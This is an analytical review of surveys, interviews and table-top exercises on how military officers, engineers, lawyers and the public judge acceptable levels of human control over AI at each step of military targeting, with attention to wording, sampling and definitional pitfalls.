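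On average, greater precision could make up for a loss of human control. Going from moderate to maximum precision raised trust by 0.11, slightly more than full autonomy lowered it. One officer wrote that any strike system without a human to hold accountable would need to be more than 95 percent accurate. This resembles the confidence thresholds that Mezzacappa and colleagues collected from soldiers, but the officer linked the number to the absence of a human.

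The number of civilian deaths had the largest effect. Systems with the most deaths scored 0.31 below those with the fewest, more than three times the penalty for full autonomy. The size of each effect depends on the range the researcher chose, so this ratio does not measure how much more officers care about civilians than about control. The lowest level of civilian deaths was between 0 and 2, and the highest was apparently more than a thousand. A range of 0 to 20 would probably have produced a smaller effect.

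*AI, trust, and the war room* presents these results as evidence about strategic decisions. But the scenario describes a technology for strikes, protection, intelligence or relaying messages, and *Trust but Verify* treats the same results as evidence about the battlefield. The experiment did not vary the level of decision. Lushenko suggests that scholars who doubt the results apply to strategic decisions could write explicitly strategic scenarios. For targeting, it seems more natural to read the results as evidence about the battlefield.

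### Cadets and other armed forces

In November 2023, Lushenko ran the same kind of experiment with nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains American university students to become officers. The cadets gave over 4,000 ratings. According to the Modern War Institute article, they trusted AI-enabled systems more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to work with systems that misidentify more targets, especially if those systems contributed a lot to the mission.

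This may be the cleanest comparison between two groups in the literature, because the surveys had the same design and were a month apart, but it is still hard to interpret. The officers were older and had years of training in targeting, so either age or experience could explain their caution. If experience is the cause, the cadets will probably become more cautious as they learn what a misidentified target means in practice, whereas a generational difference would make the armed forces more accepting as the cadets are promoted. The data can't separate the two explanations because each respondent was surveyed only once. The generational explanation is doubtful, though, because Lushenko cites research in which people born between 1997 and 2007 were sceptical of AI.

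The difference in accuracy matters more for targeting than the difference in overall trust. A cadet who accepts more false positives accepts more attacks on ordinary trucks that a program has misidentified as missile launchers, unless somebody catches the errors.

In a separate paper, *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War* (2024), Lushenko and the philosopher Robert Sparrow dispute the common assumption that junior personnel will simply trust AI. Lushenko later cited the paper as evidence that military personnel distinguish between AI on the battlefield and AI in the war room, and that they don't want to hand decisions over to machines entirely. Cadets can therefore have higher trust in AI and still want human control.

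Evidence from other countries is thinner. Jai Galliott and Austin Wyatt have studied Australian cadets, but Lushenko describes the research on Australian and Korean soldiers as more descriptive than experimental. A descriptive survey can record how many cadets object to an autonomous weapon, but it can't easily show whether they object to the autonomy, the errors or the use of lethal force. Lushenko also cites a 2025 study of senior British officers by Miron and colleagues, who found that they weigh largely the same factors as the Americans, which is some evidence that the pattern isn't limited to two American colleges.

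Ilse Verdiesen's 2017 study of Dutch defence personnel is the other European example. Lushenko groups it with work that portrays military personnel as deferring uncritically to machines, and presents the American results as contradicting that work. They contradict it only on stated attitudes. An officer can report low trust in a questionnaire and still accept a machine's recommendation in practice, which is why experiments on automation bias measure behaviour.

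### Engineers and machine learning researchers

The main surveys of technical experts are older than the officer experiments, and none seems to have a direct successor. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed 164 AI professionals at American AI companies in 2019. The RAND Corporation, a non-profit research institute, surveyed 1,178 software engineers in 2021 and published the results in 2022. RAND's sample included graduates of top-ranked computer science departments, staff of large Silicon Valley firms and staff of defence contractors. CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship* compares the two surveys.

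Neither group rejected military work in general. In CSET's survey, 38 percent felt positive about working on projects for the Department of Defense and 40 percent were neutral, which leaves at most 22 percent with a negative view. The engineers RAND surveyed had few objections to many applications, including AI that audits financial transactions, helps after natural disasters or improves battlefield supply chains.

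The engineers were also overwhelmingly comfortable with using force to intercept unmanned weapons. Software that shoots down a drone uses force but need not kill anyone, so their objection seems to be more to killing, or the risk of it, than to force. This fits the long acceptance of automatic defences such as Phalanx and Iron Dome.

The engineers' comfort fell as the scenarios became more destructive, more lethal or less supervised, and when AI moved people further from the battlefield. Seventy-one percent reported discomfort with lethal force without supervision. CSET describes the engineers as "uniformly uncomfortable" with this use. Since 29 percent did not report discomfort, "uniformly" presumably means that all three groups leaned towards discomfort.

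The engineers RAND surveyed also had significant concerns about lethal force that an AI recommends and a human decides on. In the targeting table, this is decision support with a human in the loop, which many proposals offer as the acceptable alternative to autonomous weapons. Some engineers apparently did not think a human decision was enough to resolve these concerns. They may have doubted that the human would really decide, or they may have disliked contributing to killing under any arrangement. Better oversight could address the first reason but not the second.

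CSET's survey question was closer to the second reason, since respondents judged whether they would work on a project themselves. Fifty-nine percent named causing harm as the most convincing reason to refuse. In an experiment within the survey, respondents were also more willing to work on humanitarian projects than on battlefield ones. Willingness to work on a system is a poor measure of how much human control a person would require.

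Machine learning researchers made a similar distinction. For the 2021 paper *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading conferences. Respondents overwhelmingly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but were less opposed to work on other military applications, and least opposed to work on logistics. They also had little trust in national militaries. Some may therefore oppose autonomous weapons because of who would own them, and might also oppose weapons under human supervision.

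All of these answers date from 2019 to 2021, before most people had used a chatbot. The dispute over what AI companies should supply to the armed forces has since become much more concrete. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that contract talks between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic broke down in early 2026 over autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. An engineer asked about "unsupervised lethal force" in 2021 had to imagine the kind of system that an engineer's colleagues might have argued about by now. Opinions may have moved in either direction, so the figures are best read as a record of what people thought then.

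### The missing survey of lawyers

There appears to be no published survey of military lawyers or scholars of humanitarian law on how much human control they would accept. None of the researchers above sampled either group. Any comparison of military, technical and legal experts therefore has survey data for at most two of the three groups.

Other professions' answers show that some practitioners value lawyers' involvement, but they don't show what the lawyers would approve. The officers Lushenko surveyed trusted AI about 0.09 more under international regulation than without it, and some explained that they wanted outside checks on compliance with international law. One respondent to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues called removing oversight by military lawyers and inspectors general potentially "deeply catastrophic."

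Legal publications differ from surveys because they include only the views of people who chose to write. A legal adviser who reviews software-assisted strikes every week and sees no particular problem has little reason to publish an article about it, and may not be allowed to. Without a survey, nobody can tell whether the published arguments are stricter than the views of the profession as a whole, or more permissive, as they could be if governments encourage their own lawyers to defend current practice.

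### The public as a benchmark

*Beyond Killer Robots* surveyed 1,000 members of the public in each of nine countries early in 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"), with 4 as the midpoint. The table shows the average ratings for four of the countries.

| Use of AI | United States | United Kingdom | Germany | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
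| Find enemy supply routes in satellite images | 5.22 | 5.08 | 5.33 | 5.40 |
| Recommend safe evacuation routes | 5.15 | 4.94 | 5.10 | 5.33 |
| Control drones that disrupt communications | 4.99 | 4.71 | 4.91 | 5.36 |
| Identify possible targets for air strikes | 4.85 | 4.67 | 4.92 | 5.38 |
| Suggest attack options during combat | 4.83 | 4.45 | 4.80 | 5.28 |
| Detect and destroy enemy units without human intervention | 4.31 | 3.89 | 4.15 | 5.06 |

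The last use had the lowest average rating in all nine countries, but it fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom. Americans rated it 0.91 points lower than the analysis of satellite images. More than half of that drop came at the final step, from a system that makes suggestions a human might follow to one that acts alone. The step from disrupting communications to identifying targets for air strikes, where a person might eventually die, lowered the rating by only 0.14 points.

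Set beside the surveys of experts, the American figures show a familiar order:

| American group | What people rated | Analysis or supply | Lethal use | Lethal use without human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers (Lushenko) | Trust, from 0 to 1 | 0.68 for intelligence | About 0.61 for strikes | Lower still |
| Engineers (RAND, in CSET) | Comfort | Overwhelmingly comfortable with supply chains | Significant concern if AI recommends and a human decides | 71% uncomfortable |
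| Public (*Beyond Killer Robots*) | Appropriateness, from 1 to 7 | 5.22 for satellite images | 4.85 for identifying air strike targets | 4.31 |

All three groups accept AI for analysis more readily than for lethal use, and accept lethal use least when no human controls it. Machine learning researchers, who are left out of the table because they were not all American, also put autonomous weapons last. Experts and the public therefore seem to agree on the order. The table can't show which group is stricter, because the surveys measured trust, comfort and appropriateness on different scales.

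Regulation may matter more to officers than to the public. The officers in Lushenko's study trusted regulated systems more, whereas earlier work by Kreps and colleagues, which Lushenko cites, found that changes in regulation did not affect public support for AI. Officers have a direct interest in the rules because they could be blamed for an unlawful strike. The two studies differ in other ways too, so the comparison only suggests that officers and the public differ on regulation.

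### What else could produce a gap

Two surveys from 2026 asked Americans nearly the same question about human control over lethal force. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), a poll of 1,976 adults for a Washington think tank, found that 79 percent thought a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. Among the practitioners surveyed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, only 56 percent would draw a red line at lethal autonomy without human authorization. Sampling error alone can't explain the 23-point difference, because the smaller survey has a margin of error of about 9 points either way. Practitioners may be more willing than the public to let machines kill, but the two questions were not identical.

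The wording gives reason to doubt the comparison, because the public agreed or disagreed with a general principle, while the practitioners chose from a list the red lines they would propose to prevent escalation or large-scale harm. A practitioner could oppose a drone that attacks a truck on its own and still leave that box empty, because one truck is neither an escalation nor a large-scale harm. The practitioners were clearly willing to tick other boxes on the list, as 96 percent chose a human decision on any use of nuclear weapons and 70 percent chose a ban on AI that starts military action which could trigger escalation between states. The lower figure for lethal autonomy might therefore reflect real disagreement, a narrow reading of the question or some of each.

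Wording can change the same people's answers even more. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Americans also gave an average rating of 6.05 out of 7 to the statement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Yet they gave 4.31 to a system that destroys enemy units without human intervention, when one would expect a rating near 2 if they had applied the principle consistently. The system was defensive, and perhaps some people thought that switching it on counted as human control. Others may have agreed with the principle because it sounds right. If one researcher had asked lawyers about the principle and another had asked officers about the system, the results would have looked like a deep division between the professions.

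Who agrees to answer matters at least as much. Only 1.1 percent of the engineers RAND approached completed its survey, and only 1.4 percent of those CSET approached completed CSET's. The margin of error on RAND's 71 percent is under 3 points, but it doesn't account for any difference between the engineers who answered and those who didn't.

If engineers who were uncomfortable with unsupervised lethal force were twice as likely to respond, perhaps because they felt strongly about it, the true share of uncomfortable engineers would be 55 percent instead of 71. This would happen if, for example, 1.4 percent of the uncomfortable engineers responded and 0.7 percent of the rest did. If uncomfortable engineers were half as likely to respond, the true share would be 83 percent. A difference in response rates too small to notice could therefore move the result by more than 10 points in either direction.

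The second case is plausible. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Exploring Civil-Military Views Regarding AI and Related Technologies*, two Pentagon offices paid for the RAND study, and an engineer who wants nothing to do with the military might well ignore such an invitation. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, sponsored the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues. The researchers recruited through professional networks, paid $150 per completed survey and received 111 responses to 350 invitations. Their response rate was far higher than RAND's, but they concede that people who already consider AI an important policy issue may be overrepresented. The war college students were also a convenience sample.

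The professions also overlap. ExecutiveGov, a news site on federal government, reports that almost 20 percent of the defence contractors' engineers in RAND's survey had served in the armed forces, compared with less than 2 percent of those in Silicon Valley. Comparing engineers with officers would therefore partly mean comparing veterans with other veterans, and the result would depend on how many contractors were in the sample. The engineers also shared many of the officers' worries. More than 75 percent in each of RAND's three groups considered Russia and China serious threats, and nearly 90 percent of participants thought military force would be justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies.

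Nationality could also explain part of a gap between American officers and an international group of researchers, but it would not usually be the first explanation to consider. Average support for the system that destroys enemy units by itself was 1.17 points higher in Taiwan than in the United Kingdom, a larger difference than that between the most and least accepted uses within the United States. Across all six uses, however, only about 5 percent of the variation in support was between countries, and the rest was between people in the same country.

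General attitudes probably matter more. In the nine-country data, people who rated the benefits of AI one point higher supported its military use by 0.45 points more, and people who were one point more willing to use military force supported it by 0.17 points more. If officers in some country were one point above the public on both scales, the model would predict that they support military AI by about 0.6 points more, even if they knew no more about targeting than the public. People who are comfortable with military force are more likely to become officers, and people who expect good things from AI are more likely to build it. Researchers who compared professions without measuring these attitudes would attribute the difference to expertise.

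## Interviews that compare professions

Suppose an engineer and a military lawyer both say that a weapon may aim at a suspected missile launcher but must wait for a person's approval before firing. A survey would record both as favouring a human in the loop at the "engage" step. But the engineer may want a person there because the software sometimes mistakes lorries for launchers, and may drop the condition once tests show that it makes fewer mistakes than a crew. The lawyer may want someone who can be held responsible for the attack, which better software would not provide, so the two might disagree if the software improves.

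Davidovic (2023), in *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI*, argues that people who call for meaningful human control often don't say what it is for. The paper lists five common purposes: making attacks safer and more precise, keeping somebody responsible for them, respecting morality and human dignity, giving citizens a democratic say, and keeping institutions stable. Each purpose leads to a different design. Someone who mainly wants precision might prefer a second sensor to a second person, while someone who cares about democratic consent might look to the rules a parliament sets before the war.

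The meanings of the labels also vary. *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security*, a 2025 study based on discussions with experts, uses "in-the-loop" to mean that a system requires meaningful human control. Under a simpler definition, a person is in the loop if the system does not act when they do nothing. An F-16 pilot who releases a bomb on a computer's cue meets that definition even if the pilot's control means very little. An expert who ticks "in-the-loop" could have either definition in mind, and an interviewer can ask which one and why it matters to them.

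### How a repertory grid works

Between March and May 2024, researchers from TNO (the Dutch organisation for applied scientific research), the University of New South Wales in Canberra and Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group interviewed twelve experts for two hours each. They published the results in 2025. They used the repertory grid, a technique that the psychologist George Kelly introduced in 1955 to study how individuals see the world. Interviewees choose their own terms for comparing the items the interviewer gives them.

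The experts practised for about ten minutes by comparing a cat, a dog, a fish and an elephant. An expert might say that the cat and the dog are alike, and differ from the elephant, because they make suitable pets. "Suitable as a pet" and "not suitable as a pet" are then the two poles of a *construct*, a scale that the expert has invented. For the next hour or so, the experts compared eight human-machine systems in the same way, three at a time. The interviewer asked which two were alike from the perspective of control and how the third differed.

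Suppose the three are a Reaper drone, a munition that searches for radars and a small drone that searches for a particular person. One expert might pair the munition with the small drone because people make their last decision about either before launch, whereas the Reaper's operators remain in control throughout. The resulting construct runs from "continuous" to "prior" control. Another expert might pair the Reaper with the small drone because both can kill a chosen individual, while the munition attacks equipment. Both pairings are reasonable, but the experts who made them would have different ideas of what matters about control.

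Each expert then rated all eight systems from 1 to 5 on every construct. The researchers added one construct of their own, moral permissibility, to every grid. Afterwards, the experts explained their moral ratings during about twenty minutes of open questions.

The sorting above is invented, but one expert did produce a construct called "control moment". The table shows the expert's ratings for it and for moral permissibility.

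| System | What the human does | Control moment (1 = continuous, 5 = prior) | Moral permissibility (1 = high, 5 = low) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Drives it | 1 | 1 |
| Reaper drone | Flies it and guides its weapons from a distance | 1 | 2 |
| Anti-radar loitering munition | Enters a radar signature, then launches it and loses contact | 5 | 2 |
| Anti-personnel mini drone (hypothetical) | Uploads a picture of a face, then launches it and loses contact | 5 | 5 |
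| Robot run by a language model | Types instructions of any kind | 3 | 2 |
| Robot teammate (fictional) | Gives it orders, as to a junior soldier | 3 | 1 |
| Cyber-attack agent | Releases a virus that nobody can recall | 5 | 3 |
| "Cogwar" (cognitive warfare) agent | Tells it what false stories to spread on social media | 3 | 5 |

On the four-degree scale, the anti-radar munition and the mini drone both have full autonomy at the "engage" step, since nobody can approve or stop the attack after launch. This expert gave them the same rating for control but very different moral ratings. A survey question about "full autonomy when engaging a target" would have allowed only one answer for both.

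In the same grid, the expert rated the car and the Reaper as low on "situational awareness" and the mini drone as high. These ratings make sense if the expert was rating the machine, since an ordinary car perceives nothing and the mini drone recognises faces. They are odd if the phrase refers to the human, because a driver has to be aware of a great deal. When the researchers later drew up a shared vocabulary, they defined situation awareness as something the human requires. Two people could easily agree that a weapon needs "high situational awareness" when one means the human's awareness and the other means the machine's.

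### Which systems the experts saw as alike

The twelve grids contained 156 constructs, an average of 13 per expert, and 1,248 ratings. The researchers used principal component analysis to find patterns in the ratings. This method treats each system's 156 ratings as coordinates in a 156-dimensional space. It finds the directions in which the eight systems differ most and uses the top two as the axes of a flat chart, where systems with similar ratings appear close together.

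These two directions accounted for 70 percent of the variation (42 and 28 percent). Random ratings would have produced less than 40 percent, so the experts evidently saw some of the same similarities even though they described them in different words. However, part of the pattern comes from the method, because the interviewers had asked for constructs that separate the systems.

The language-model robot and the robot teammate ended up close together, as did the anti-radar munition and the mini drone. The cyber-attack and cogwar agents formed a looser pair. The systems probably paired up this way because a person talks to the two robots, launches the two munitions and loses contact with them, and never physically meets the two software agents.

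The experts' moral judgements of the systems differed even when the level of human control was similar. On average, they rated the cogwar agent as the most wrong, with the mini drone close behind, but their ratings of every system varied widely. Some condemned the mini drone because they expected its facial recognition to be unreliable, while others saw no fundamental difference between it and the anti-radar munition. They also disagreed about the two robots, which people instruct through conversation. Some thought these more acceptable because working as a team keeps humans closely involved. Others worried that a person could give such a robot very loose instructions and so obscure what was immoral about the task.

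Many of the experts also said they needed more context, such as how a developer had tested the algorithm and under what conditions a force would use it. Surveys rarely let respondents say this.

### The words they shared

Two researchers sorted the constructs by meaning, revising each other's groupings until they agreed. They placed 111 of the 156 into 17 "common constructs", each mentioned at least twice. Another 26 were unique to one expert, and the researchers set aside the remaining 19 because their meaning was unclear.

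They also measured how much the experts disagreed on each common construct by taking the standard deviation of the experts' ratings for each system, then averaging the eight results. A figure near 0 means that the experts gave each system nearly the same rating. The table shows eight of the 17 common constructs.

| Common construct | Poles | Times mentioned | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Low to high | 16 | 1.3 |
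| Destructiveness | Non-kinetic to kinetic effects | 14 | 1.0 |
| Timing of control | Continuous to "set and forget" | 12 | 0.7 |
| Trust | Hard to easy to develop | 7 | 1.4 |
| Human involvement | In the loop to out of the loop | 6 | 0.8 |
| Moral sensitivity | Insensitive to sensitive | 4 | 1.4 |
| Team membership | Part of the team to not part of it | 3 | 2.1 |
| Abortability | Always to hardly ever possible to abort | 2 | 0.6 |

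Autonomy was the most popular idea and one of the more disputed. The experts agreed much more about when a human exercises control than about how autonomous a system is. Survey questions about timing, or about what happens if the operator does nothing, would probably get more comparable answers than questions about how much autonomy is acceptable. Disagreement over team membership was extreme, since three ratings on a five-point scale can't produce a figure above about 2.3. Some of these numbers may partly reflect how the researchers grouped ideas, though. If they put two different ideas under "autonomy", the ratings would vary even if the experts agreed.

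The experts had few constructs in common. For each pair of experts, the researchers divided the number of constructs both had used by the number of different constructs they had used between them. The average was 0.18, which is about what two experts with ten constructs each would score if they shared three. No construct appeared in all twelve grids. There is no benchmark for the score, because apparently nobody had calculated it for a repertory grid study before. The interviewers had also encouraged variety by showing everyone a diagram of five perspectives on control, from the technical to the organisational.

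The published results don't show whether the experts disagreed mainly across disciplines or within them. The researchers report results for the twelve experts as a single group and keep the individual grids private to protect the experts' anonymity. The sample had four specialists in engineering and AI, four in human factors (the study of how people work with machines), three philosophers and one military expert, but no legal group. All were leading figures in their fields, had more than ten years' experience and were based in Australia or the Netherlands.

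The choice of systems also limits the targeting table, because none of the eight is a decision support system that recommends targets. The experts might have had a lot to say about such a system.

### From shared words to a design map

The researchers turned the common constructs into a map for engineers. The map has three layers: *functional requirements*, which come from the problem or the users' goals; *design requirements*, which engineers choose; and *derived requirements*, which follow from those choices. Lines between the layers show dependencies.

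A drone's need to stay hidden can affect how much autonomy it has, which can in turn affect the operator's awareness of the situation. Suppose a drone has to watch the launcher without being noticed. It must limit its radio signals, so it can't keep sending requests for approval and needs more autonomy. The operator then has less need to follow events in real time, and probably less ability to. A decision about stealth has moved the drone from human-in-the-loop towards full autonomy, possibly before anyone has discussed how much human control is acceptable.

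The map shows which options exist and how they interact, but not which are good enough. Two of the researchers had already argued in *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2024) that meaningful human control varies with the setting and with the abilities of the people and machines available, rather than being simply present or absent.

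### Dutch officers, lawyers and programmers

The grid study had almost no military participants. For *Ethical Oversight Under Fire*, Schipper (2025) interviewed eleven people about autonomous weapons and the Royal Netherlands Army: four operational commanders, two legal advisers, two policymakers from the Ministry of Defence, two military AI specialists and a Ukrainian drone commander. This is a Radboud University master's thesis, and one student did all the analysis, so it deserves less weight than a study in which several researchers check each other's interpretations. But few sources include lawyers, soldiers and programmers discussing delegation in the targeting cycle itself.

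One legal adviser described the targeting cycle as a series of checks ending with a legal one, in which staff must justify the expected collateral damage by the military benefit before the attack can go ahead. A policy expert said that in dynamic targeting, this judgement moves to a lower level of command, where people have much less information.

The commanders' main objection to delegation concerned judgement. An officer said that the acceptable level of collateral damage depends on the importance of the target, the circumstances and experience, and that a device "simply cannot" assess it. The officer would also want to consider arresting an enemy instead of killing him. These objections apply mostly to the "target" step, and an officer who holds them could still let software find and track the truck.

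But a former officer who now works in the drone industry was willing to let the system make its own decisions within limits set by a commander. The commander first specifies the area, the period and the types of target, and can also require human approval. A former commander who works in industry added that when an identification is uncertain, the system should hold fire and, if it still has a connection, refer the case to a human. Another interviewee doubted that a machine could identify targets well enough, and wanted to keep a human in the loop. So the interviewees with military backgrounds disagreed about how much the system should decide on its own.

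The technical specialists objected to particular kinds of software. A military programmer would use neural networks, which learn from examples, to recognise objects, but insisted that the step from seeing something to firing must be "procedural", with explicit if-then rules. Investigators can check afterwards which rule the system applied, and one interviewee considered this more ethical than a soldier's reliance on experience. Explicit rules don't guarantee human control, because a weapon could follow them and fire without human approval. The programmer also argued, in spring 2025, that AI finds correlations and can't reason about cause and effect. AI systems reason far better now, so this objection is probably somewhat weaker.

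The policymakers looked for limits that would last. One worried that if drones are allowed to fly the last mile to a target by themselves to escape jamming, the next manufacturer will offer two miles, and the one after that three. A policymaker also proposed stricter control as systems become more autonomous and their surroundings more complex. A defensive gun can have considerable freedom at sea, where there are few civilians, but an air-defence system on land might mistake an airliner for a target. The Ukrainian commander raised a more practical problem, saying that manufacturers are reluctant to share the libraries of target data that such weapons need.

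Most of these interviewees would probably choose human-in-the-loop control for an attack near a town. But their reasons suggest different exceptions, for areas without civilians, tightly defined missions, or perhaps software whose decisions are easy to audit. The professions also overlap, since one interviewee was a captain who builds AI models and another combined legal work with duties in a drone battalion.

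Schipper identifies three weaknesses in the Dutch system of oversight, which arise before, during and after an attack:

- **Legal review of new weapons.** Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. A single review before purchase suits a rifle better than software that changes with each update. The army has no formal rule for when an update requires a new review, and it lacks enough data to train a system fully and then test it on separate examples.
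- **Delegation in the targeting cycle.** The cycle relies on people to apply the law to the situation in front of them. If a system selects and attacks targets by itself, the legal protection depends on how reliably it does what the commander expected.
- **Accountability afterwards.** Dutch investigations try to trace an attack to a responsible person. With an autonomous weapon, responsibility may be spread among programmers, companies and commanders, and one interviewee pointed out that nobody can hold a commander to account for a failure that the commander could not have foreseen.

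There is some hope for the third weakness, because a machine can log everything it detects and does, whereas soldiers forget things or protect their comrades. But a loitering munition usually destroys its log along with the target, so some interviewees suggested sending a second drone to watch.

All three conclusions are partly predictions, because the army did not yet use the weapons in question. Schipper also based the interview questions on an existing oversight framework, and the topics included accountability and legal rules, so it is not surprising that accountability and legal review emerged as problems. The interviews are more informative about why the interviewees considered them problems.

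### RAND's earlier interviews

*Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Morgan, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2020) reports on 29 expert interviews conducted at RAND during a 2017–2018 study for the U.S. Air Force. The researchers asked 24 of the experts a common set of open questions and spoke to the other five informally. The same difficulty with terms appeared in these interviews. The experts had no agreed definition of AI, yet they tended to name the same benefits. Their concerns fell into three groups: dangerous mistakes such as attacks on the wrong targets, a greater risk of war, and operators who trust AI's output too much.

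The last of these concerns is automation bias, so some experts evidently had doubts about human approval well before the recent reports from Gaza and Ukraine.

Robert Latiff, a retired Air Force major general, told the researchers that commanders should be responsible for autonomous weapons, as they are for other weapons. Morgan and colleagues concluded that commanders should specify in advance how much autonomy is allowed in each tactical situation, much as the Dutch former officer later proposed. They recommended that a human normally authorise each use of lethal force, but that some systems be able to operate under supervision or with full autonomy when the situation requires it. They wanted humans to be able to override any system, so even a "fully autonomous" one would be human-on-the-loop whenever somebody was watching it.

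### Reasons without numbers

Interviews like these can show what experts mean by a word, why they set a limit and what might persuade them to change it. The groups are too small to show how common a view is, and are even smaller than the group of 22 soldiers who answered the confidence questions. Even if the researchers had chosen the four engineers in the grid study at random and all four had rejected the mini drone, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of all engineers who would reject it would run from about 51 to 100 percent.

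More interviews would help, but the time required rises quickly. Comparing three professions with two-hour grid interviews of 90 people in each would take 540 hours, not counting the time to group the constructs. It is more practical to use a few interviews to write a better survey, as RAND did when it used its experts' input to develop 26 questions for about 2,500 members of the public. A survey for experts could ask when a human must be able to intervene, what that person is there to do, and whether the answer would change if the machine made fewer mistakes than the human.

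## Group exercises and design proposals that assign control by stage

*Table-Top Exercises on the Human Element and Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Persi Paoli, Spazian and Anand, 2021) describes six exercises that the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) ran between September 2020 and June 2021. In these exercises, 198 technical, military and legal experts from 75 countries talked through imaginary attacks and scored how much human control each step should have. UNIDIR wanted to inform diplomatic talks on autonomous weapons and used the scores mainly to start a discussion, so the exercises were not a survey. Still, no other published work seems to compare all three professions at each step of an attack.

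### Four scenarios and five steps

UNIDIR compares targeting to an iceberg, with the attack above the water and the rules of engagement, target vetting and advance estimates of collateral damage below it. After a trial run, the organisers limited the exercise to the attack itself to leave more time for discussion. They also excluded planning software and machines that only gather intelligence. The results therefore apply to weapons with some autonomy during an attack, but not to software that adds targets to a list beforehand.

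The exercises used the steps of dynamic targeting, with "fix" and "track" merged, and the same four degrees of control, though UNIDIR calls full autonomy "human off-the-loop". Each expert chose a degree of control for every step, first without a scenario and then for each of four scenarios, making 25 choices in total.

All four scenarios took place on land, in a war between two states. They differed in whether the target was fixed or mobile, whether people were inside it and whether the attackers knew its location. The risks of civilian casualties and of damage to civilian or dual-use infrastructure (used by both civilians and the military) were each either low or high. Afterwards, the experts rated how much factors such as the terrain, the type of target and the predictability of the weapon had influenced them.

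All the experts had to pick the "most suitable" degree of control, but technical experts judged what the technology could do now or in the near future, military experts judged what would give an advantage, and legal experts judged what the law would permit. Suppose an engineer and a lawyer agree that a drone could track the truck without supervision, and that this would be unlawful near a school. The engineer would mark full autonomy and the lawyer would mark more human control. Some of the differences between professions may therefore come from their answering different questions.

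### Where the experts wanted a human

The experts did not reach a consensus. Most preferred options that kept some human involvement, and few chose either direct control or full autonomy at every step. The table shows which options each profession tended to choose.

| Step | Technical experts | Military experts | Legal experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find, fix and track | On-the-loop or full autonomy | On-the-loop or full autonomy | In-the-loop where the risk to civilians was higher |
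| Target, higher risk to civilians | Open to in-the-loop | Open to in-the-loop | Leaned towards direct control |
| Target, lower risk to civilians | Open to looser control | Open to looser control | Open to looser control |
| Assess | Direct control or in-the-loop | Spread over in-the-loop, on-the-loop and full autonomy | Direct control or in-the-loop |

Persi Paoli and colleagues report results for the "engage" step only for the experts as a whole. On average, the experts thought this step needed the strictest control in most scenarios. This order, with the most autonomy for finding targets and the least for attacking them, matches the results of the surveys of officers, engineers and the public.

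Those surveys could not have detected the disagreement at the "target" step. The legal experts and the others differed over whether staff or software should check the law and estimate the harm. Direct control and human-in-the-loop both require a person to act before the attack, so whether a machine may attack on its own was not in dispute. If asked only whether a human should approve each strike, the two groups would probably have agreed.

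The military experts' relaxed view of assessment is harder to explain, and the published results give no reason for it. An officer might happily leave the step to software if he thinks of it as comparing photographs of a destroyed truck, but it also includes deciding whether to attack again, and a lawyer with that decision in mind would not leave it to software.

### What changed the answers

Risk to civilians had the clearest effect. It made the legal experts stricter about finding and tracking, and it made all three groups stricter at the "target" step. At the "engage" step, the experts were less strict when the risk to civilians was low or non-existent and the attackers knew where the target was. In those cases, their choices were spread almost evenly over all four degrees of control.

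That result can't show whether the low risk or the known location mattered more. The five features allow 32 combinations if each has two values, and the experts saw only four. A conjoint experiment like Lushenko's, which combines features at random, could separate the effects.

Experts also thought that the right degree of autonomy at one step could depend on the degree at the steps before and after it. An analyst who has personally identified the truck as a launcher might let the weapon fire unless someone aborts, but might want to approve the shot if software made the identification. Four degrees at five steps allow 1,024 arrangements, and an expert could reject an arrangement even if each of its parts seemed acceptable alone. A survey that asks about each stage separately would miss such objections.

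The military experts disagreed about weapons that lose contact with their operators. Some saw the ability to keep working without a communication link as an important advantage, while others objected that a commander could no longer monitor the weapon or intervene. The legal experts considered both human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop control potentially acceptable, but they assumed that the link would always work.

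If the link breaks, a weapon that needs approval holds fire, but a supervised weapon attacks because no veto can reach it. Jamming therefore makes the supervised weapon fully autonomous without anyone deciding that it should be. For such cases, the legal experts wanted technical and military measures to prevent unlawful actions. Persi Paoli and colleagues describe how a military drone that loses its link can start a countdown, fly to an agreed area, circle there and eventually return to base. A weapon with this routine would abandon its attack on the truck, which should satisfy the legal experts but gives up the advantage that some of the officers wanted.

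The exercises show less about the effect of time pressure, because the organisers did not vary urgency. Military experts named speed as a benefit of autonomy and said that time limits would affect their choices. It remains unclear whether a legal expert who wanted direct control at the "target" step would give it up if the launcher was about to drive away.

### Problems with the group results

The scenarios made the experts' answers more specific than most survey answers, but the published results describe tendencies without giving vote counts. If legal experts "opted more" for direct control, a narrow majority or nearly all of them may have chosen it. Persi Paoli and colleagues say they did not collect the scores for statistical analysis. The experts also discussed the problems together, so a persuasive speaker could have influenced several answers.

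Governments nominated some participants and UNIDIR invited the others. An officer nominated by a defence ministry may defend the ministry's position even when asked for a professional judgement. The appendix lists 71 countries, including the United States, Russia, Ukraine and India. China, Israel and Turkey are absent, although all three develop military drones.

Persi Paoli and colleagues conclude that systems which carry out every step without human control or supervision are not technically feasible, militarily desirable or legally permissible. The claim about feasibility is the most outdated. In 2020 and 2021, technical experts described AI as brittle and likely to fail on slightly unexpected inputs, and the organisers asked everyone to assume only gradual progress over the next five to ten years. AI has improved much faster than that. The military and legal experts relied on the same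 assumptions about performance, so some of them might now answer differently. Others would not, particularly if they object to the lack of a responsible person.

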